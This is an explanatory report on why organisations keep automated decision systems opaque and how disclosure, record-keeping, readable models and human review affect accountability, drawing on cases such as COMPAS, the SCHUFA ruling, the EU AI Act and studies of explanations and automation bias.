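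Organisations that build or use automated decision systems have reasons not to serve the public as well as they could. They pay to improve their systems, while other people suffer much of the harm from mistakes. Outsiders see the decisions but not the choices behind them, so they cannot easily tell whether a mistake was avoidable. Disclosure would help them, but it could expose the organisations to lawsuits, criticism and competition. Organisations will therefore tend to exaggerate the case for secrecy, even if their managers mean well.

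As a result, the organisation is likely to put too little effort into accuracy and to concentrate on the errors for which someone will blame it. A court that releases a defendant who then commits a crime may face public anger, but few people notice when it detains someone who would have done no harm. PredPol, a tool that forecasts where crimes will happen, had a false-alarm rate of between 99.4% and 99.9%, depending on the type of crime. Cofone and Strandburg say this is because the police departments that buy it complain about missed crimes but not about false alarms.

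These incentives remain after automation, which only changes who exercises judgement and when. When the developers of Amazon's résumé-screening tool chose its training data, they extended the bias in managers' individual hiring decisions to every applicant.

The claim that private firms are agents of the public is the most debatable part of this account. A lender's managers also have duties to its owners, and they could argue that a firm that obeys discrimination law has done everything the public asked of it. Cofone and Strandburg acknowledge that the proper scope of such duties is contested. The case for disclosure holds either way, because the law sets a standard, the firm has a reason to fall short of it, and nobody outside can check.

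### The error-profile test

Cofone and Strandburg propose looking first at an organisation's error profile, meaning how often it makes each kind of mistake, to judge whether it might be using secrecy as cover. Publishing these rates would not show applicants how to cheat or competitors how to copy the system. Suppose a benefits agency's tool produces the following results.

| | Accepted | Refused | Error rate |
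|---|---|---|---|
| 900 eligible applicants | 810 | 90 | 10% |
| 100 ineligible applicants | 2 | 98 | 2% |

The tool decides correctly for 908 people out of 1,000, but an agency that accepted everyone would decide correctly for 900. Nearly half of the people the tool refuses (90 of 188) are entitled to the benefit.

The tool makes 45 wrongful refusals for every wrongful acceptance, but this ratio exaggerates the imbalance because there are nine times as many eligible applicants as ineligible ones. A tool that was wrong about 10% of each group would still make nine wrongful refusals for every wrongful acceptance. Error rates are a fairer comparison, and by that measure the tool is five times as likely to be wrong about an eligible person as about an ineligible one.

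The next step is to decide how good the tool is overall. An imbalance between the error rates matters little if both are low, and if both are high, the tool needs justifying even when they are balanced. Cofone and Strandburg set no cut-offs because what counts as low depends on the decision and requires both expert and political judgement. Wrongly refusing one in ten eligible people seems too high a rate to call low when they may need the money for food, so this tool is probably of moderate quality.

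A tool of moderate quality should be judged by whether society would choose its imbalance between the two kinds of error. Criminal courts are supposed to prefer letting ten guilty people go free to punishing one innocent person. For food stamps, Cofone and Strandburg think that refusing a family in need is almost certainly worse than helping a family that could manage without. A benefits tool should therefore lean towards acceptance, but this one leans towards refusal.

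That is a good reason to ask the agency for an explanation, but it does not prove bad faith, because the same table could result from any of several causes. Eligible people who lack payslips may be hard to identify, so reducing wrongful refusals could be expensive. The tool may only do a first sort, with caseworkers reviewing every refusal. A less creditable possibility is that the agency worried about auditors, who notice improper payments more readily than they notice people who were entitled to help and gave up. Or nobody may have thought about how to balance improper payments against wrongful refusals.

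Further disclosure could help tell them apart. Suppose the developers' test records show that a lower threshold would have wrongly refused 45 people and wrongly accepted 30. By keeping the higher threshold, the agency chose 45 more wrongful refusals to avoid 28 wrongful payments, and it should have to defend that choice. If the records instead show that halving the refusals would have meant accepting nearly every ineligible applicant, the agency's choice is much easier to defend.

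The tool wrongly accepted only two people, so the agency has evidently tried to keep ineligible people out, which makes its fear of gaming more believable. If the tool already accepted many ineligible people, the same concern would look like an excuse. But the 90 eligible people it wrongly rejected could use the information to correct their applications. If publication helped 30 of them and led the tool to accept 5 of the 98 ineligible people it now rejects, total errors would fall from 92 to 67.

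An average error rate can hide differences between groups. If 300 of the eligible applicants were migrants and the tool wrongly refused 60 of them, the error rate for migrants would be 20%, compared with 5% for everyone else. Cofone and Strandburg regard such gaps as a stronger warning sign than a general imbalance, especially when they affect people with little power to complain.

The main practical difficulty is finding out who was really eligible. An agency that checks only the people it accepts could find the two wrongful acceptances but none of the 90 wrongful refusals. Cofone and Strandburg suggest estimating the error rates by reviewing a sample of cases more thoroughly. Any duty to publish these rates would therefore have to include a duty to re-examine some refusals.

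### Who should receive what

Cofone and Strandburg propose an alternative to publishing everything or nothing, in which an organisation would routinely publish its error rates and the distribution of its decisions across groups. If these showed an unexplained imbalance or disparity, a court or regulator would presume that the organisation had to disclose more unless it could show why it should not. How much more it had to disclose would depend on the audience.

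| Audience | What it could receive | What the organisation might withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Error rates, results by group, the system's objective and a description of the training data | Details that people could cheaply exploit |
| Decision subjects | Information that lets them correct mistakes or become more eligible | Details that only help people to appear eligible |
| An oversight body | The details that would be risky to publish | Little, if the body keeps them confidential |
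| Competitors | Enough to improve on the product, perhaps after a delay | Details the firm needs to keep for a time to recover its costs |

These audiences overlap, since an applicant or a competitor can read anything the public can. The oversight body matters because it could review information without revealing it to them, much as a magistrate examines the police's grounds for a search warrant without alerting the suspect. Cofone and Strandburg assume that disclosure to such a body leads to accountability, but acknowledge that ensuring this is a complex problem. The body would need enough staff and expertise to use the information it received. Whether applicants would understand the information given to them is a separate question.

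### COMPAS and *State v. Loomis*

US courts have been more willing to find ways to proceed without secret information than to order its disclosure. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his six-year prison sentence in Wisconsin because the judge had considered his COMPAS scores, which rated him a high risk. He argued that he could not test the scores' accuracy while the developer kept its method secret.

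The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his challenge. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into the scores, even though he could not see how the program weighed them. It also found that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. The court did set conditions for future cases. Judges must explain which factors other than the score support a sentence, and any report that contains a COMPAS score must warn them that:

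- the developer does not disclose how it calculates the scores
- the scores rely on group data and cannot identify a particular high-risk individual
- some studies have asked whether the program disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk
- nobody had completed a study to validate it on Wisconsin's population
- its developers did not design it for sentencing.

A judge can learn from these warnings to be careful, but not how much to discount a score of, say, eight out of ten. The court could have learned more without revealing the trade secret by having an independent expert examine the formula in confidence.

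In ProPublica's data from Broward County, Florida, COMPAS had similar overall error rates for Black and white defendants, but the types of error differed by race. Among people who did not reoffend, the program had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as higher-risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as lower-risk. Someone who looked only at accuracy would have missed this difference. Cofone and Strandburg consider this kind of pattern a strong sign that the designer's interests differ from the public's.

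The developer replied that a high score meant about the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. The two findings are compatible. Suppose that in both groups, 60% of people rated high-risk reoffend and 20% of people rated low-risk do. In one group of 100, the program rates 50 people as high-risk. Twenty of them do not reoffend, and neither do 40 of those rated low-risk, so the program has wrongly flagged 20 of the 60 people who do not reoffend, or 33%. In a second group of 100, it rates only 20 people as high-risk. Eight of them do not reoffend, and neither do 64 of those rated low-risk, so it has wrongly flagged 8 of 72, or 11%.

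Unequal error rates can therefore arise without neglect by the designer, because one group has a higher recorded rate of reoffending. But the record may be unfair. Cofone and Strandburg note that COMPAS counts a new arrest as reoffending, although racial bias affects who gets arrested. As in the benefits example, unequal error rates justify an investigation but don't settle its outcome.

### The SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings

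European law gives people a more direct claim to an explanation, and two rulings by the CJEU have settled who must provide it and how trade secrets affect it. In the first case, a woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, about her score. The agency told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, made the decision.

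In December 2023, the CJEU ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Had it ruled otherwise, both companies might have avoided giving a useful explanation, because the lender did not know how the credit agency SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA could say that it had not made the decision. An agency whose scores lenders rely on this strongly may score people automatically only if this is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. It must also provide meaningful information about the logic involved.

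Under the 2025 ruling on Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which entitled CK to an explanation she could understand, a firm that claims a trade secret must still give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the firm's interests against those of the person seeking access and decides how much that person may see. National law cannot exclude access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake.

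This is close to Cofone and Strandburg's idea of giving an oversight body what the public cannot have. Unlike in *Loomis*, the authority or court must see the secret before deciding whether the person needs it. However, CK's right applies only to decisions that count as automated. If a lender's staff treat a score as one consideration among many, the lender may not be drawing strongly on it, and the applicant may have no right to an explanation of the score's logic.

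### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act could help in such cases because it also covers decisions that are only partly automated. It applies when an organisation relies on the output of a high-risk AI system to make a decision that significantly affects someone. High-risk uses include credit scoring and assessing eligibility for public benefits. The affected person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use AI, explains that these organisations must answer the requests themselves, using information from the developer's instructions.

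Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier but did not change that date. It postponed three sections of Chapter III, which set out the rules for high-risk systems, but Article 86 is in a different chapter. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also shows that the Act's general starting date did not change.

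It is unclear from the law's text whether anyone can use the right in Article 86 yet. The postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, which now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and benefits. They also include the developer's duty to provide instructions. A lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk before then, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to. An applicant could reply that the legislators amended dozens of provisions and left Article 86 unchanged.

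Under the amended Act, the rules apply to high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but a private lender that never significantly changes its model's design has no such deadline. Its applicants would still have their rights under the GDPR.

### How much organisations actually disclose

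The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores how much companies disclose about the general-purpose AI models they build, such as the language models that agencies adapt for their own work. The average score out of 100 rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, although the 2025 edition is not directly comparable because it added new questions and companies. That year, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. This range suggests that much of the secrecy is a choice. The companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and how people use their models.

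Legal duties to publish do not guarantee disclosure. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit and notify candidates. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. These counts do not show how many employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do.

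Public registers of government algorithms have similar gaps. The UK made its register mandatory for central government departments in February 2024, but the register held only 33 records by January 2025, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee. In the Netherlands, the Court of Audit found in 2024 that central government organisations had put about 5% of their 433 AI systems in the national register. Not every system had to be registered, so the missing 95% are not all violations. The auditors relied on the organisations to report their own systems, so the true total may be higher than 433.

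## Haste, outsourcing and missing records

Much knowledge about a decision system is lost without anyone hiding it, because the work passes between many people and few of them expect questions later. Even an organisation that wanted to disclose everything could disclose only what someone had written down or remembered.

### The explanations that delegation depends on

Strandburg's *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (2019) distinguishes three roles in large decision systems. Agenda setters, such as a legislature or a company's board, decide what the system is for. Rulemakers turn that aim into criteria, and adjudicators apply the criteria to each case. All three depend on what Strandburg calls explanatory flows. Agenda setters need to know why the criteria serve their aim, and adjudicators often need to know what a criterion is based on.

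How much an adjudicator needs to know depends on how much discretion she has. A court can apply a drink-driving limit without knowing why legislators chose that level. But a judge who may depart from a recommended sentence can't sensibly decide whether to do so without knowing the reasons for the recommendation. Similarly, a caseworker who may overrule a risk score needs to know what it is based on. Otherwise, if she knows that a claimant has just left hospital, she can't tell whether the score already reflects this, and she might count it twice or leave it out.

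Having to explain a rule can also improve it, because people notice gaps when they write down their reasons. US federal agencies usually have to publish a proposed regulation with its justification, then respond to major criticisms. An agency that buys a decision tool may never go through anything similar, even though the tool also contains rules. Strandburg points out that even if nobody can explain the model, people can still explain many of the choices around it, such as how staff should combine its output with other information.

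### What each handover loses

Suppose a city wants to find tenants at risk of losing their homes so that it can help them early. The policy team means everyone who might have to leave, including families who would move in with relatives before their landlord went to court. But it asks the data staff for "evictions", and they supply court records, which leave out those families.

The data staff also find that 200 of the 1,000 tenants in the file have no recorded income. They fill the gaps with the average for the other 800, which is €1,800 a month. The 200 tenants are mostly paid in cash and earn €1,000 a month on average, so the file now overstates their incomes by an average of €800. If clerks had lost forms at random, the same method would have left the overall average about right. The modellers receive 1,000 complete rows and see nothing wrong.

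Many modellers would struggle to handle gaps in their data even if they knew about them. *To impute or not to impute* (2025), a survey of people who build machine-learning models, found that most could not make informed decisions about missing data. More years of experience did not help, and 57% had never practised handling missing data in a course.

Modellers add their own assumptions, such as that next year's rents will resemble this year's. Practitioners interviewed for *Talking About the Assumption in the Room* (2025) said that people forget assumptions they don't write down as soon as they notice them. Some organisations required a separate section for assumptions, but in others people mentioned them in passing in a change log. Internal projects often had little serious documentation.

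If the modellers work for a vendor, the city may receive only a user manual and some training. Strandburg thinks these may be enough for people operating a finished product, but not for people who need to work out decision criteria together. The vendor's data scientists know their methods but not housing policy, and confidentiality agreements may discourage them from talking openly. Nobody asked the city's housing staff, who could have warned them about tenants paid in cash.

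Finally, a caseworker receives a score from 1 to 10. The policy team wanted to identify tenants at risk, but the score measures how closely a tenant resembles people whose landlords took them to court, and it is based partly on a guess at the tenant's income. The caseworker cannot tell this from the score. She may notice that families who move in with relatives always score low, but it isn't clear whom she should tell.

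### The records a reviewer would need

Nobody in the city thought to record these choices, an example of the unwitting opacity that Jennifer Cobbe, Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh describe in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*. They suggest that efforts to explain models may make the problem worse by drawing attention away from everything else a reviewer needs to know.

Cobbe, Lee and Singh base their alternative on English administrative law. A court that reviews a public body's decision generally examines how the decision was made, for example whether the official considered all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, rather than whether the outcome was right. With good records of the inputs, the training data and how staff used the output, a court could check much of this without understanding the model's calculations. They call a system reviewable if its records make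 such checks possible, and they list the records organisations should consider keeping.

| Stage | Steps | Records to consider keeping |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Problem definition, impact assessment, procurement | The aim and the reasons for it; minutes of meetings; who assessed the risks and what changed as a result; contracts, specifications and rights to audit the supplier |
| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | Where the data came from; how staff treated missing values and chose proxies; methods tried and rejected; how developers defined success, and the test results |
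| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | Operating procedures and staff training; inputs, outputs and software version for each decision; what the user saw and did; what happened afterwards |
| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | Why and how an audit took place, its findings and any repairs; what the organisation released, to whom and on what legal basis |

For the city's tool, a note on pre-processing would have shown that 200 incomes were estimates, and a record of the problem definition would have mentioned families who leave before a court case. Records of use have to describe what staff actually did, because daily practice often differs from the official procedure.

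If an organisation kept every record, reviewers could have too much to search through, and a leak could expose personal details about vulnerable people. Cobbe, Lee and Singh therefore recommend keeping records that are relevant to the likely reviewer, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible. To do this, the organisation must predict what reviewers will ask, which people responsible for unwitting opacity failed to do. The list should help with that, but it is a proposal, and Cobbe, Lee and Singh say that implementing it needs more research.

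### Why people skip documentation

The broadest evidence comes from *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 161 studies of industry practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. Most of the studies used interviews, with 27 participants on average. The 28 that used surveys had 201 respondents on average, though the number varied widely.

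Studies before 2023 often found no documentation of matters such as fairness, because organisations did not see why it was important and gave staff little reason to write it. More recent studies describe companies that assign the work to particular people, and some count it towards those people's performance targets. But teams still follow different standards, and it is often unclear who is responsible for the documentation. Models also change so quickly that records are hard to keep up to date, and some practitioners fear that documentation is becoming a formality. More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development.

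These findings mostly rest on what practitioners told researchers. Only two of the studies ran controlled experiments, and only nine included participants from Asia. The findings are good evidence of the obstacles people notice, but they cannot show how much documentation would improve if a company removed one.

*TechOps* (2025), which offers templates for the documents that the EU's AI Act requires, found that many practitioners did not know about those requirements, citing 13 participants on this point. According to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), documentation commonly falls to staff who are not experts in machine learning. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) offers an economic explanation that is not based on a survey. Thorough documentation takes money and cooperation between separate teams, and outsiders can rarely tell whether it is complete, so even a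 company with nothing to hide gains little by doing it well.

Language models could write some of the documentation. Developers surveyed for *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026) wanted AI to keep documentation accurate and up to date, but one complained that the current focus was on "AI slop that nobody will ever read or maintain". Another thought that the models could not yet fully explain why something had been done. This may remain difficult, because code often doesn't show which alternatives its author rejected.

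### Old code and borrowed components

Undocumented code becomes harder to understand as its authors leave. Suppose a programmer stops a crash by entering 1 January 1900 wherever a tenant's start date is missing. Years later, the city decides to help long-standing tenants first, and the system puts tenants with missing dates at the top of the list. The programmer has retired, and nobody else knows that the 1900 date stands for a missing one.

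Developers often have to work around such gaps. *Factors Impacting Developer Efficiency* (2026), a study that followed developers over time, recorded 86 cases of time spent searching for information and 93 of missing technical knowledge. In interviews, participants also mentioned poor documentation and old systems that were hard to understand.

An organisation may know even less about components it didn't build. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that over 60% of the models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them, have no model card, the standard document that describes a model. Developers report accuracy for fewer than 15%. Many of these models may be experiments that nobody uses, so the problem is probably smaller among deployed systems. But commercial vendors also often describe components vaguely or leave them out, which leads evaluators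 to skip critical items, warns *Closing the Software Understanding Gap* (2025), a report by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and three defence and intelligence bodies.

The "software understanding gap" in that title arises when manufacturers build software that greatly exceeds their ability to understand it. Understanding a system means being able to verify that it works, safely and securely, in normal, abnormal and hostile conditions. The agencies blame decades of investing more in producing software than in ways of understanding it. In one of their examples, twelve F-22 fighter jets were flying from Hawaii to Japan in 2007. As they crossed the International Date Line, an unexpected software condition crashed an onboard computer, and navigation, fuel and communication systems failed.

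CISA and its partners wrote the report as a call to action. They illustrate the software understanding gap with incidents but do not measure it. Many of the incidents are cyberattacks, which matter less for a housing tool than for a pipeline. Still, the problem extends beyond the agencies that signed the report. NASA's *Closing the Software Understanding Gap* (2026) describes it as directly relevant to NASA's own missions.

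In *Understanding*, a paper on how engineers justify confidence in critical systems, Bloomfield (2026) argues that better verification would not be enough. Even if engineers proved that software met its specification, someone would still have to judge whether the specification suited the real world and explain the result to the people deciding whether to use the software. Bloomfield adds that outsourcing, reliance on suppliers and the loss of expertise between generations make both tasks harder.

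Bloomfield also warns of "epistemic debt", which builds up when software gains functions faster than people gain the understanding needed to correct it. The idea comes from research on AI-assisted programming, so it is less certain how well it applies to other engineering work. His proposed remedy, still a work in progress, is for each person involved in a decision to write down what they understand about the system so that others can challenge their understanding. For instance, the manager who approves the city's tool would have to explain why court records are an adequate measure of who might lose a home.

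### Whether a readable model would do as well

Some of the opacity in a finished system comes from choosing a complex model. The usual justification is accuracy. Strandburg explains that a more complicated function can always fit the training data more closely, but a close fit to past cases does not guarantee good predictions about new ones.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that organisations often give up readability without gaining accuracy. When the inputs are already meaningful, such as age or the number of missed payments, she finds that complex and readable models often perform about equally well. One of her reasons is that when many models are about equally accurate, a situation called a large Rashomon set, at least one of them is likely to be readable. A readable model also helps developers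 find mistakes in the data, and correcting them may make the next version more accurate.

Rudin's best-known example predicts whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences
- anyone with more than three previous offences.

These three rules were about as accurate as the secret COMPAS score, which is strong evidence that the courts did not need a secret formula for that accuracy. It is weaker evidence against neural networks, because COMPAS may itself be a fairly simple formula.

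A complex model can conceal mistakes, as in a medical case Strandburg describes. Researchers trained a neural network to identify high-risk pneumonia patients, and it did very well in tests. They also built a less accurate but readable model, which showed that the data made patients with asthma look low-risk. Asthma actually made pneumonia more dangerous, but these patients had good outcomes because hospitals routinely treated them in intensive care. The network had presumably learned the same pattern, but nobody could see it. Tests on past patients would have counted these mistaken predictions as correct, so part of the network's advantage in accuracy may have been worthless or even harmful.

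Recent comparisons on tabular data (data in rows and columns, like a benefits file) give some support to both sides. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) tested seven kinds of generalised additive model against seven common machine-learning methods on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. An additive model draws a separate curve for each input and adds up the results, so a reader can see, for example, how the score changes with income.

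*Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann et al., 2025) presents a neural network that outperformed earlier methods on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. The strongest methods it was compared with were also complex, so the result does not show how much accuracy an organisation would lose by choosing a good additive model. The case for neural networks is stronger for images and free text, where a single pixel or word means little by itself.

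An organisation can find out which kind of model is more accurate on its own data by training both and testing them on new cases. If a network were right for 85% of 10,000 people and an additive model for 84%, the network would make 100 fewer mistakes. The organisation would have to decide whether that justified the risk of missing an error like the one about asthma. But Rudin acknowledges that readable models can take more effort and expertise to build, so an organisation in a hurry may never make the comparison.

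## The limits of human comprehension

Being able to read a model does not help users who cannot follow it. A caseworker may see every weight in a scoring formula and still be unable to predict how it will score the next claim or notice when it has made an error. Memory, expertise, time and institutional capacity each limit what people can understand, and easing one limit may not ease the others.

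### Four limits

Working memory is the capacity to hold information in mind and use it at once. Suppose a rule gives two points for each missed payment and one for being under 25, and refuses anyone with four points or more. A clerk can apply it in her head. If the rule had 40 such items, she would probably lose track of the total, even though each item would be just as simple.

Pen and paper would solve that problem, but not a lack of expertise. Someone who has never studied logistic regression might think that a weight of 0.7 adds 70 percentage points to a claimant's risk.

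Experts are also limited by time. A reviewer who has ten minutes for a case with 300 inputs has two seconds for each, which is enough to read a number but not to check it against a document. If combinations of inputs matter, there are also 44,850 pairs to consider, which would take nearly 25 hours at the same rate. An explanation that picked out the ten most important inputs would give the reviewer a minute for each, but the reviewer would then depend on the method that chose them.

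The fourth limit is institutional capacity. Five such reviewers, each working seven hours a day, could check 210 cases a day. If their agency decided 1,000 cases a day, nearly four-fifths would go unreviewed. Giving each case twenty minutes instead of ten would halve the number they could check.

An institution may also lack capacity because nobody has the job. Rost points out that no US body monitors sentencing tools such as COMPAS across states, and that jurisdictions do not share data on how well the tools perform. The Food and Drug Administration, by contrast, keeps a database of harmful events involving medical devices and can issue recalls. A published formula that nobody had the job of examining would be "nominal transparency", the term Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) use in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* for disclosure that its audience cannot understand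 or use.

### Predicting what a model will do

Simulatability is how well a person can work out a model's output by hand or in her head. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) distinguishes two ways of testing it. In forward simulation, a person sees a case and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, she sees a case with its output and explanation, then predicts the model's output for an altered version of the case.

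*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) uses a model of New York flat prices that is easy to simulate. The model adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracts $260,000, so it values a flat with two bathrooms and 1,000 square feet at $1.44 million. Anyone who can do that sum can also work out that losing a bathroom lowers the prediction as much as losing 350 square feet.

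Even small models can strain people's memory. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, asked 340 people to predict how a neural network would rate a wine's quality or whether it would classify a mushroom as edible. Each case had only six attributes. Some participants saw a list of weights that approximated the network, some saw a decision tree, and some saw both. Across 27,600 trials, weights helped most with wine, where the attributes had roughly linear effects, and rules helped most with mushrooms, where the effects were not linear. People predicted less accurately when they had to remember the rules than when they could read them, but this difference did not appear with weights.

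Participants also did worse on counterfactual tasks, in which they had to change an attribute to get a different output. A rejected applicant faces this kind of task when she tries to work out what to change before applying again.

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers now use language models instead to predict a system's decisions from an explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that the models can make these predictions without relying on the explanation. Their success would then show little about whether a caseworker could use it.

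### Catching the model's mistakes

Someone who can predict a model's output may still not notice when that output is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested both abilities in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of flats with the help of a model that used either two features of a flat or eight, with its formula either visible or hidden. Everyone saw the same flats, and the two models' rounded predictions were the same for almost all of them. Differences in behaviour should therefore have come from how the researchers presented the model.

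As expected, people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's output. But on ordinary flats, they followed the model no more closely than people who had the hidden eight-feature version.

The researchers also included flats that the model overpriced, such as an invented one with three bathrooms, one bedroom and 726 square feet. The formula values it at about $1.5 million because it adds value for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula stayed closer to this inflated figure than people who could not.

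| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Effect of seeing the formula on unusual flats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | People corrected the model less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | People corrected the model less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates before seeing the model | No detectable difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning that the flat was unusual | People corrected the model less without the warning; no detectable difference with it |

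Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the formula gave people too much to look at, so they missed the odd combination of rooms. The fourth experiment supports this explanation because a warning that drew attention to the rooms removed the effect. In the first two experiments, the participants who saw all eight weights also did worst at predicting the model's output and the price.

The participants were members of the public, and both models were linear formulas for the same neighbourhood. A valuer who knew the area might have noticed immediately that a flat with three bathrooms and one bedroom was unusual. Still, the experiments show that making a model visible can hinder its users, so an agency should not assume that doing so will help.

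### The feeling of having understood

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines the results of earlier experiments. On average, people performed better with AI advice and an explanation than with no support, but only slightly better than with the advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so even this small benefit may be an overestimate.

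Average results across tasks can hide cases where explanations are useful. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments. In one, people tried to detect deceptive writing, and all three kinds of explanation made them more accurate. In the other, people judged the sentiment of a text, and explanations hardly helped, which is unsurprising because they contained little that people could not already see in the text.

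People can also believe they have understood an explanation when they have not. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 graduates line graphs and asked which of two classes an AI would assign to each. The class depended on whether a particular stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley. Highlighting showed participants where to look, but they had to work out what to look for during 20 practice rounds with feedback, before making 20 predictions without it.

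With fully correct highlighting, participants predicted 69% of the AI's decisions, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Some did very well, while others stayed close to 50%. Only 14 of the 51 people in this group could name the peaks and valleys afterwards, and 31 named something else. Some people in the experiment predicted accurately while describing the wrong pattern. A caseworker in that position might handle familiar claims well but give an applicant a false reason for a refusal.

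Participants' ratings of the explanations were related to their accuracy only when the highlighting was fully correct. Caseworkers usually can't check whether an explanation is correct, so they can't rely on their sense of having understood it. The evidence that visible models create false confidence is weaker. In the first flat-price experiment, people trusted the predictions of the visible two-feature model 0.25 points more on a five-point scale than those of the hidden eight-feature model, but there was no significant difference in the second experiment.

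Baer and colleagues used artificial graphs and a simulated AI so that participants could not draw on prior knowledge. Random variation in the lines may have made a perfect score impossible. Half the participants finished within about 12 minutes, so the results are weak evidence about staff who use a system for months.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. People may act on wrong advice, or overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

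Inaccurate AI advice can also mislead experts. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates. The AI improved their performance overall, but they abandoned correct answers for wrong ones after seeing inaccurate advice at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

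The experts never repeated the task without the AI, so some of these reversals may have been ordinary inconsistency. The study is also small.

Researchers measure how far advice moves someone with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If an expert says 40%, the AI says 60% and the expert settles on 50%, the expert has moved 10 of the 20 points toward the AI's estimate, so the AI's advice has a weight of 0.5. In a related statistical analysis, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the expert's own. They call this anchoring, a tendency to give too much weight to information received early on. But they cite research suggesting that a weight of about 0.5 is usually reasonable when the advice is well-intentioned and independent. The influence is a fault only if people give bad advice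 as much weight as good advice.

People can also rely on a model too little. Poursabzi-Sangdeh's participants did better on ordinary flats with a model than without one, but they would have done even better by copying its predictions. Baer and colleagues cite studies in which explanations made people follow an AI whether or not it was right, and others in which explanations reduced excessive reliance.

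An agency cannot judge its reviewers by how often they overrule the system, because overruling helps only if a reviewer can tell which decisions are wrong. Suppose a system makes 90 correct yes-or-no decisions out of 100. A caseworker who always agrees with it will also be right 90 times. If she overrules 20 decisions at random, she will on average correct two mistakes and create 18 new ones, so she will be right only 74 times.

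Overall accuracy can fail to reflect differences in how people use advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people made pretrial decisions with and without a risk score. In some conditions, seeing the score widened the racial disparity in their decisions.

### Canada's visa triage system

The people a decision is about usually have less information than caseworkers. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) studied a system that Canada's immigration department uses to sort applications for temporary resident visas. They compared two official documents (an impact assessment and a peer review by the National Research Council) with what applicants wrote on Reddit.

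The impact assessment has 65 questions about risk and 41 about reducing it, but only nine of the risk questions call for a long written answer. According to the assessment, the system sorts applications by complexity and automatically finds some applicants eligible. Only officers can refuse an application, and they make the final decision on every application without seeing the system's rules or analysis.

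According to the peer review, the model is a decision tree. The reviewers praised its transparency but recommended experimenting with more complex models. The department kept decision trees because they were easier to explain. The impact assessment describes the algorithm as not difficult to interpret, but gives little detail about which features the system uses or how it defines complexity. Many of the supporting documents, such as those on bias testing, are not public.

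Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit communities about Canadian immigration. Software grouped the posts into 42 topics, and the researchers closely read the roughly 160 posts (about 5%) in the three topics specifically about temporary resident visas.

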